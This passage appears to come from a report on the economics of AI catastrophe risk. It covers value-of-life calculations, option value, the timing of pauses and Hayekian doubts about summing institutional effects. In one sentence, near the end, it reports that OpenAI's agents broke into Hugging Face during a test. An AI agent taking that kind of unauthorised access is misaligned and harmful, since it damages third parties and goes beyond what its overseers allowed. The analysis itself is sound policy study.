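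The assumption could also be too optimistic. In Jones's model, extra spending can be useless but never harmful. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worries about what $100 billion a year would do in such a field. The rough figure of $100,000 per person is a sound estimate of what safety would be worth, but it doesn't show how far spending can increase safety.

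### A package of measures for one government

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a list of measures that the American government could fund, rather than looking for the best share of GDP to spend. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war), they calculate that the risk of such a catastrophe is about 1.85 percent per decade.

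Their list includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. The total cost would be $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They then calculate the benefit in four steps.

1. They assume that the measures lower the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
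2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. They discount the benefit at 7 percent, as if all of it came at the end of the ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

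The package passes the cost-benefit test even though most of these choices count against it. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

The result depends most on the assumption that the measures reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this by imagining a large set of worlds that look like ours on the available evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but is not evidence for it. With their other inputs, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so the cautious version would fail if they had overestimated the effect by a factor of two.

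The package is also mostly for pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures could pass a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost per year. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes on which to base the same calculation.

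A government can fund some items and reject others, so the AI measures should pass a cost-benefit test on their own. With the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That seems modest to anyone who accepts Ord's 10 percent estimate, but someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower would need much more evidence that the research works.

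On the same assumptions, the whole package would be worth about $50 billion to Britain, because Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values a prevented death at roughly £2 million. That is far less than the package costs, but Britain could still gain by joining other countries and paying a share.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. And a government that did accept it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, so voters would reject the policy. They think leaving future generations out loses little safety, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each later measure reduces risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that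 an engineered germ escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point.

### Life-years gained and life-years risked

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the years of life people could gain from superintelligent AI with the years they would risk. In the simplest model in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly death rate at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching AI now raises life expectancy as long as

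(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so for any risk below 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 percent. Discounting also has a large effect. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 and 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay brings a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. Delay is therefore worthwhile roughly as long as the risk falls each year by more than 2.5 percent of the chance of success. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's rule would have people launch once the chance of killing everyone falls to about 19 percent.

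The table gives some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Discount rate | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | None | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 1% | 3% | No delay | No delay | 29 years | 76 years |
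| 10% | 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |

The case for delay is strongest when the initial risk is high and safety work makes steady but moderate progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Discounting favors longer delays because it reduces the value of the distant years that a successful launch would add. Doubling the quality of life after launch favors shorter delays.

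Bostrom also considers moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing before its full release. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, and assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few months and 25 percent for another year. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause ranges from zero to about 16 months across his eight scenarios. If ordinary medical progress lowered death rates first, fewer people would die during the pause, and the best pause would be longer. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

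The statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent. A critic in the discussion of the paper expects people to quote its calculations in support of acceleration, even though those calculations assume away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replies that counting only existing people is one part of a wider moral view, and that he would not defend that part alone as the correct view. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a government would have no justification for using only that part.

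### The calculations side by side

| Calculation | Main inputs | Result | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption; growth rises from 2% to 10%; relative risk aversion is 2 | Accept a risk of up to 4.9%, or 29% if AI halves the death rate | Relative risk aversion and longer life |
| Jones on spending | 1% risk, half of it removable; $10 million a life; a year's GDP removes half the removable part | 15.8% of GDP a year as published, zero if all ten years' costs count | Size of the risk and effectiveness of spending |
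| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion cost; risk falls by 0.1 points; $7 million a life; 7% discount rate | Benefit of $646 billion | Assumed fall in risk |
| Bostrom | 40 years of life without AI, 1,400 with it; no discounting | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97% | Length of life after a successful launch |

The results are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone could support the $400 billion package and also accept a 4.9 percent risk in return for faster growth. Weitzman's infinite expected loss doesn't arise in any of the four, because each puts a finite value on the worst outcome.

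### From small risks to the death of everyone

The first three calculations rely on the value of a statistical life, which researchers infer from small risks. Shulman and Thornley say these risks are usually around 1 in 10,000 a year. Their package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year over the decade, so they don't have to extrapolate the figure to larger risks.

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to much larger risks. His rough calculation has people paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, which many could not afford. His full spending model partly allows for this, because giving up each additional dollar matters more as people's consumption falls. The acceptable risks of 29 or 33 percent in his earlier paper are harder to defend. Wages in dangerous jobs don't show how much people would have to be paid to accept a one-in-three chance of death, so those results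 depend almost entirely on the shape he chose for the utility function.

Multiplying by the whole population is reasonable when everyone's risk falls slightly, whether the danger is a car crash or a rogue AI. But multiplying $7 million by 330 million does not give a price for the death of all Americans, because nobody could pay or receive the resulting $2.3 quadrillion, which is more than 80 years of American GDP.

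Even for a small change in risk, the figure may leave out part of what people care about. A disease certain to kill 1 percent of Americans and an AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing all of them pose the same risk to each person and have the same expected death toll, about 3.3 million. But after the disease, 99 percent of Americans would still be alive to raise the orphans and keep the country going. A worker who takes extra pay for a dangerous job also expects her children to live on if she dies. Jones treats the two cases as equal but acknowledges that many people would consider the AI risk worse, which would justify stricter limits on risk.

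How much stricter is unclear, because people's views on extinction depend on how researchers ask. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for such moral concerns. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

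The value of a statistical life therefore works reasonably well for assessing a measure that slightly lowers everyone's risk of death, but it probably undervalues preventing extinction. It is also a poor guide to how large a gamble a society should accept.

### Who is counted

Jones's spending model and Bostrom's paper count only people alive now, and Shulman and Thornley count only Americans. About 80 percent of the life-years saved by Shulman and Thornley's package would go to Americans already alive. Those benefits alone, worth about $517 billion, would be enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test.

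Adding future people usually makes safety more valuable, but not always. Jones's growth model counts later generations at a discount. With relative risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption from AI, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. A lower death rate with unchanged births makes the population grow faster forever, so AI adds an enormous number of lives in the model. In a version with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

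Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now has a larger effect on the comparison. If extinction takes away only the 40 years that living people expect to have left, a chance at 1,400 years easily outweighs that loss. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which also counted possible future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

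Averages also hide conflicting interests among people alive today. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption would do more for them. In Bostrom's, a dying patient gains from a fast launch, while a healthy child has more to lose. Yet everyone would get the same launch date, which a few companies or governments would probably choose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since such actors might respond to a safer system by launching it sooner.

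### Effects besides death and consumption

All four calculations describe the future mainly by how many people are alive, how long they live and, in some versions, how well off they are, so they leave out a catastrophe in which people survive under the permanent control of an AI system or a small group using one. The AI Impacts survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so an analyst who put the survey's 10 percent figure into Jones's formula would be counting disempowered people as dead. Jones's models don't include political freedom or the value of living in a world that people still understand.

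Shulman and Thornley also count no benefit from preventing smaller disasters, such as one that kills 4 billion people, though they point out that their measures would make these less likely too. Adding those benefits would strengthen their case. But safety measures can have side effects. A delay might postpone a cure for cancer, as Bostrom stresses, and a government that can stop a laboratory from training a model might use that power for other purposes. Jones's spending model leaves out such side effects and counts only the money spent.

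The calculations also assume a single decision-maker who can choose spending, growth or the launch date for everyone. An agency would need to estimate how rival countries would respond before using any of Bostrom's delays in a real analysis.

Most of the models fix the risk in advance, but there are exceptions. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled slower adoption when harms may be irreversible. Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of his model. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait before launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an earlier launch.

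## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Delaying a decision is worth more if people learn something in the meantime that could change it. Economists worked out how to calculate this added value in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land, and the same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system.

### Release now or wait

Suppose a company can release a system now or later. Releasing it now brings an immediate benefit of 10. The system then turns out to be either safe, which brings another 100, or dangerous, which causes an irreversible loss of 500. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the expected value of releasing now is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50.

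If the company waits and learns nothing, it gives up the 10 and then faces the same gamble, which has an expected value of 40. It should therefore release now. But if it will learn whether the system is safe before it has to decide, it can release a safe system and scrap a dangerous one. Waiting then has a 90 percent chance of bringing 100 and otherwise brings nothing, so its expected value is 90.

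Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the general result in 1974. An analyst who replaces an uncertain future with its average will favour irreversible steps too often, because she leaves out what people could learn by holding back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a piece of land that an owner can preserve or develop. If X is the later payoff from going ahead, and holding back pays nothing, the quasi-option value is

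E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

In the first term people learn X before they choose, and in the second they choose based on the average. For the AI system, the difference is 90 − 40 = 50. It can never be negative, because people who learn more can still make the choice they would have made otherwise. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term slightly differently, as the value of waiting minus the value of the best commitment today. That gives 90 − 50 = 40, because it also subtracts the 10 that the company loses by waiting.

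The 50 is the expected loss that waiting avoids, a 10 percent chance of losing 500. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now as long as the immediate benefit is below 50. Waiting can be better even if the tests are imperfect. If they detect a dangerous system with probability s and never flag a safe one as dangerous, waiting is worth 40 + 50s. That is better than releasing now if the tests detect more than one in five dangerous systems.

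Fisher stresses that flexibility and learning are each worth nothing without the other. The original result covered all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Changing the example

Each row of this table changes one thing about the example.

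| Change | Release now | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Wait for the truth: 90 |
| The company can undo the loss at no cost | 100 | Wait for the truth: 90 |
| Only a release reveals the danger | 50 | Wait: 40 |
| A trial on a tenth of users reveals it, at a tenth of the loss | 50 | Trial: 86 |
| The same trial, but a dangerous system does all its damage | 50 | Trial: 41 |
| Waiting costs lives worth 45 | 50 | Wait for the truth: 45 |
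| A rival may release a riskier system first | 50 | Wait for the truth: 40 |

If the company can undo the loss for less than 100, it should release the system and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Waiting provides no information about a danger that only a release can reveal. A small trial may reveal it with limited harm, but only if the harm grows with the number of users. A tutoring program that gives wrong answers does a tenth of the damage if a tenth of the pupils use it. But a single malicious user might be enough to cause a pandemic with a system that can design a pandemic virus, so even a small trial could cause the loss it was meant to prevent.

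Waiting can also do irreversible harm, so an analyst has to count the irreversible effects of both acting and waiting. If an AI system is delayed, some people will die of diseases it might have cured in time, and these deaths drive the results of Bostrom's model of launch timing. The OECD makes the same point about climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, but warming that happens while governments wait may be permanent.

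The last row assumes that releasing now would prevent the rival from releasing its own system. If the company waits, there is a 50 percent chance that the rival releases a system with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. That release is worth −10 to society, so waiting is worth 40 on average. Waiting would be better than releasing now if the chance of the rival's release were below 40 percent.

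### What counts as irreversible

Cass Sunstein turned the economists' result into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Environmental statutes and treaties often require special care with irreversible harm, but almost everything is irreversible in some sense. A principle that covered every irreversible loss would forbid everything, even playing tennis instead of working, because the afternoon can't be recovered.

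Sunstein separates several meanings of "irreversible." People often call a harm irreversible when it is impossible, or extremely hard, to restore what was there before, as with an extinct species. This meaning concerns how serious the harm is. Economists who write about options mean the loss of flexibility that comes from committing resources nobody can recover, such as money spent on a factory with only one use. In later work, Sunstein also discusses losses that nothing else can make up for, such as the loss of an ancient forest, even if people end up just as rich.

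Sunstein argues that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. This payment is like the price of a financial option, so it has a limit. In the original example, society should pay up to 40 for the chance to wait and learn. He also accepts that precautions can themselves be irreversible, since a company that builds expensive equipment to comply with a rule can't get its money back if the danger proves imaginary. He has a separate principle for catastrophes, which draws on maximin when nobody can assign probabilities.

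Publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because the company can't recall the copies. If it lets customers use the model only through its own servers, it can still switch the model off. A rule that delayed publication for six months while outsiders tested the model would preserve the option to withhold the weights. Researchers who need the weights would lose six months of work, and the delay would be worth that loss only if the tests had a real chance of changing the decision.

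### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that makes such options hard to use. While a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. Collingridge gave the example of a royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

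The dilemma shows that "waiting" can mean two opposite things. In the economists' example, the company waits by not releasing the system. When a government waits for evidence before it regulates, companies can go ahead, so the irreversible step may happen in the meantime. *Radical Optionality* argues that acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, while acting too late may leave a government unable to govern the technology. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, which helps preserve the option to act later.

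Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies whose mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to correct. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a similar conclusion about research, arguing that governments should fund designs that companies neglect. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry then stuck with it. AI developers may likewise concentrate on a few designs, and by the time one proves harmful, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it. Funding these alternatives costs little compared with delaying a whole technology, but it helps only with harms that people survive long enough to correct.

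### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) analyzes how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In its model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of these sectors can't switch back to the old one.

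People start with a belief about the chance of a disaster, μ, and become more confident with every year that passes without one. A sector should switch when its gain today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new technology suits the sector. If a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, d is the damage per unit of quality, and ρ is the discount rate.

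In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. If no disaster occurs, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Half the sectors that adopt can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Solving the condition above with these figures gives the following dates.

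| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The safest sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-improving technology should enter the safest sectors sooner, because it outperforms the old one sooner. The paper's most surprising result is that it should reach the riskier sectors later. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that cannot stop using it loses more each year. A yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at 2.6 percent forever has a present value of 71, and one that grows at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500. The benefits of a safe technology also lie so far in the future that a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison.

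The argument holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The size of the effect also depends on growth continuing forever at almost the discount rate. If growth slowed after a century, the present value would be far less than 500. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the dates.

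In this model, companies would adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If regulators know too little to set such taxes, they could still keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of a disaster has fallen.

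This analysis assumes that people learn about the risk at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They would find out about a potential disaster just as soon if every sector held back, so holding back doesn't delay learning. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might instead speed up learning, or raise the risk.

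### Learning from use

Gans changes that assumption. In his model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with learning from tests that don't require real-world use, which he calls "lab learning".

A two-period example shows the difference. In each period, full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 5. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, people should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. The table shows how learning changes what they should do in the first period, assuming lab tests find half of all harms.

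| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Adopt fully below 32% | Adopt fully below 12%, partly from 12 to 23% |
| Learning in the lab | Adopt fully below 20%, test first from 20 to 33% | Adopt fully below 15%, test first from 15 to 33% |

These limits come from the payoffs in the January 2024 manuscript. The manuscript's printed formulas give 46 percent where the table has 32 percent, and 27 percent where the table has 23 percent, but adoption has a negative expected value at the levels the formulas give.

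If people can reverse the decision to adopt AI, the chance to learn from using it is a reason to adopt it even when it looks like a bad bet. If they can't, an optimist should hold back a little, and a slightly pessimistic person should try a little. If people can learn from lab tests instead, neither has any reason to adopt AI just to learn about it.

Gans thinks lab tests work well for products that behave the same way in a lab as in the world, such as medicines and building materials. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. Early tests can also make a useful technology look harmful. AI that writes essays may discourage students at first but later give them a personal tutor, so a regulator who relied on early tests might delay it.

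He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says they have precedents in earlier information technology. His case is strong for these harms, because societies can survive the first instances and respond. It doesn't apply to a loss of control that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to respond if it did.

### Learning from safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), starts from recent proposals to slow down the leading AI companies. Supporters of these proposals promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to avoid delaying AI for so long that a rival catches up. Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

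In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. It doesn't reduce the total danger of the steps, and it lengthens the time in which a dangerous model is running. Without safety research, delay makes a catastrophe more likely.

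A month's pause is worth

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model during the pause. Li Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month's pause at the usual level of safety research is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, or about a twelfth of the total hazard. Its value falls as the models become more dangerous and is negative after month 15.9, when little of the journey is left to protect.

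Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons stop applying. If research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so the gain from perfect timing is small.

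Keeping both promises is harder. Built without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need 17.2 months to close that gap, and it has 30 months if the rival is a year behind. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

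Li Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the company can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the 69 percent level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years.

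These results depend on the productivity of safety research, which Li Gan had to assume. The value comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regulated path would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, which the paper treats as the effect of a one-year pause. The model therefore can't show that pauses work, because their effect is an input. It also assumes that the company obeys, that the danger ends when development does, and that lessons from weak models protect against strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost between weak and strong models, learning first keeps both promises only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

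*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, shows that a company can also gain knowledge without waiting. If the company takes the extra computing power from its customers instead of from capability research, every new model arrives on time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent under the same assumptions. A government that refuses any delay could still ask companies to do this.

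### When waiting pays

The papers disagree about speed mostly because they assume different sources of information. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives with time, Joshua Gans that it comes from use or from a lab, and Li Gan that a company must produce it with computing power it could use elsewhere. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on what people do during it. In 2026 the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the source. Li Gan reports that they found the best worst-case guarantee comes from a speed limit that adapts to what people have learned.

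For advanced AI, the source of information probably differs from one danger to another. Developers can test in a lab whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Waiting is most valuable here, since the loss would be irreversible and the tests don't require a release. AI tutors for children are closer to the opposite case. Schools can try them on a small scale and stop if they do harm, so a long delay would deprive children of useful help and reveal little about the tutors' effects.

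Dangerous behaviour by AI agents fits neither case neatly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so the test both revealed a danger and caused harm. Joshua Gans assumes that lab tests are harmless. Li Gan's model comes closer, because it treats training a stronger AI as dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it. To learn safely, a developer would have to delay some of its tests and use the time to isolate them better.

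Before asking for a delay, a government should therefore be able to name a finding that would change its decision, say who will look for it, and estimate how likely they are to find it in time. It can then compare the expected loss avoided with the cost of the delay, as in the release-or-wait example. If the possible loss has no finite value, as in the dismal theorem, any chance of learning would justify any finite delay, so the comparison is no help.

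This procedure works for harms that someone has already thought of, because testers need to know what to look for. Some effects of a technology appear only after people have reorganised their lives around it. For example, the royal commission could have tested cars for years without learning that they would lead to the growth of suburbs.

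## Whether the effects of fundamental institutions can be listed

Cars changed where people live, work and shop, and therefore what people would lose if a government restricted cars. A *fundamental institution* has even wider effects. It is a system of rules, such as property, democracy or a legal order, that shapes most other choices in a society. David Hume, Friedrich Hayek and Jon Elster each gave reasons to doubt that anyone can list the effects of such a system and add them up. If they are right, and if advanced AI resembles an institution in this respect, no one can calculate whether the world is better off with advanced AI.

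### Single acts and whole schemes

Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, noticed that virtues do good in different ways. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour has helped him whether or not anyone else is generous. But Hume wrote that the benefit of justice "arises from the whole scheme or system", and that a single just act may do harm. He compared generosity to a wall, which gets higher with every stone, and justice to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the others.

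Suppose that ten times a year a court decides whether a poor family must repay a rich miser, and that letting the family keep the money would do $200 more good each time. Counted case by case, leniency gains $2,000 a year. But once lenders learn how the court decides, they make 100 fewer loans, each worth $500 to the country, for a loss of $50,000. An analyst who studied one case would miss this loss entirely, because no lender stops lending over a single judgment.

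An analyst could find the benefit of a system of justice by comparing two ways of running the courts, and she could then add it up like any other benefit. Hume judged justice in this way himself. *Of Justice* calls public utility the "sole origin" of justice, and in it Hume imagines a world where nature gives everyone whatever they want, so that rules of property would be useless. His argument still allows the analyst to add up effects, but it requires her to compare whole legal orders. This is much harder than comparing judgments, because a legal order has far more effects than a judgment and there are far fewer legal orders to compare.

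### Rules as a response to ignorance

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, makes a more radical objection. He argues that people have rules because they don't know what each action will lead to. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will crash, so the law forbids all of them to drive. If people could foresee every effect, they would choose the best action each time and need neither law nor morals. A method that begins with the known effects of each action, as Bentham's does, therefore assumes away the reason for having rules. Hayek calls this the "constructivist fallacy", because it treats society's rules as if someone had designed them for known purposes.

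A utilitarian can answer that she adds up the effects of rules instead of actions. Hayek replies that a rule's effects depend on all the other rules people follow. A law that lets creditors seize a debtor's house has very different effects in a country with honest courts and a bankruptcy law than in a country with neither. To judge one rule, the analyst has to take the rest as given, so she can't justify the whole set in the same way.

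The number of possible legal orders doubles with each additional rule that a country could either have or not have. If there were only 20 such rules, an analyst could compare each one with its absence in 20 calculations, but to rank every possible order she would have to evaluate 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million.

Hayek also doubts that anyone could write down what the rules are for. In his account, groups came upon useful rules without knowing why they worked, and the rules spread because those groups prospered or others copied them. A rule is like a hammer, which people can use for purposes its maker never thought of. Much of the experience behind a rule exists, he writes, "not as an awareness of an enumerable list of situations" but as a tendency to act in a certain way.

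Hayek thinks people can still criticize a rule by judging how well it fits the others, which he calls immanent criticism. In his example, landowners customarily let water run off and damage their neighbours' land. When one of them begins to prevent it, his neighbours' plans go wrong less often, and the new practice may spread. Hayek thinks people can repair the system piece by piece in this way but can never redesign the whole.

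Hayek writes that rules which have evolved may be good at preventing frequent small disturbances of the social order but not "rare causes of its total disruption". Societies learn from the troubles they meet often and survive. No society has yet met an AI system more capable than people, so neither survival nor imitation can have selected rules for dealing with one. Someone who cites Hayek against new rules for AI therefore can't also claim that the old rules reflect experience of the danger.

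### What a restriction prevents

Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, applies the same point to restrictions on freedom. A government that restricts something usually has a definite result in mind, but nobody knows what people would have done if it had left them alone. Officials therefore compare a visible gain with the possibility that some unknown person would have done something useful. If they decide each case on its merits, Hayek argues, they will restrict freedom nearly every time. He dates this case-by-case approach to 1882, when Jevons, who had accepted Bentham's criteria for measuring pleasure, wrote that economic policy has no hard and fast rules.

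An omission that always skews estimates in the same direction is a bias, and analysts can correct for it if they know roughly how large it is. Suppose an economist studies old restrictions and finds that the unforeseen losses averaged $30 million per restriction. An agency could then add $30 million to the estimated cost of the next restriction without knowing what it would prevent. But the economist can observe these losses only where something similar went ahead elsewhere, for example in a country without the restriction.

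The correction also depends on the unforeseen things people do being good on balance. Centuries of experience support this assumption for ordinary commerce. But someone free to build a dangerous technology may also do unforeseen harm, and a restriction would prevent that harm as well as the unforeseen benefits. People disagree about which would be larger for advanced AI, and Hayek's argument can't settle the disagreement because it depends on the benefits being larger.

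### Whether Hayek escapes the sum

Hayek does say how to judge a legal order. He writes that people do the best they can if they increase the opportunities of "any unknown person picked at random", and he denies that this requires any idea of the total utility produced.

The two tests are closer than he suggests. If u₁ to uₙ measure how well each of n people does, the expected result for a person picked at random is

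(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people. As long as the population stays the same, the two rank every legal order identically. Hayek could reply that he means people's opportunities, not their welfare, or that nobody could calculate either figure. But the first reply only changes what goes into the sum, and the second applies to his own test as well.

He was also willing to compare whole societies. In the 1971 essay he writes that people learn much from experience about how well different social and economic systems work, but little about how one arrangement would work in a different setting. Šimo (2025), in *Was Friedrich August Hayek a Utilitarian?*, quotes his later claim that following socialist morality "would destroy much of present humankind and impoverish much of the rest". She still argues that he was not a utilitarian, because he valued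 liberty for its own sake and mentioned its benefits mainly to persuade people who valued it too little. She defines a utilitarian as someone who makes utility the only or the overriding test.

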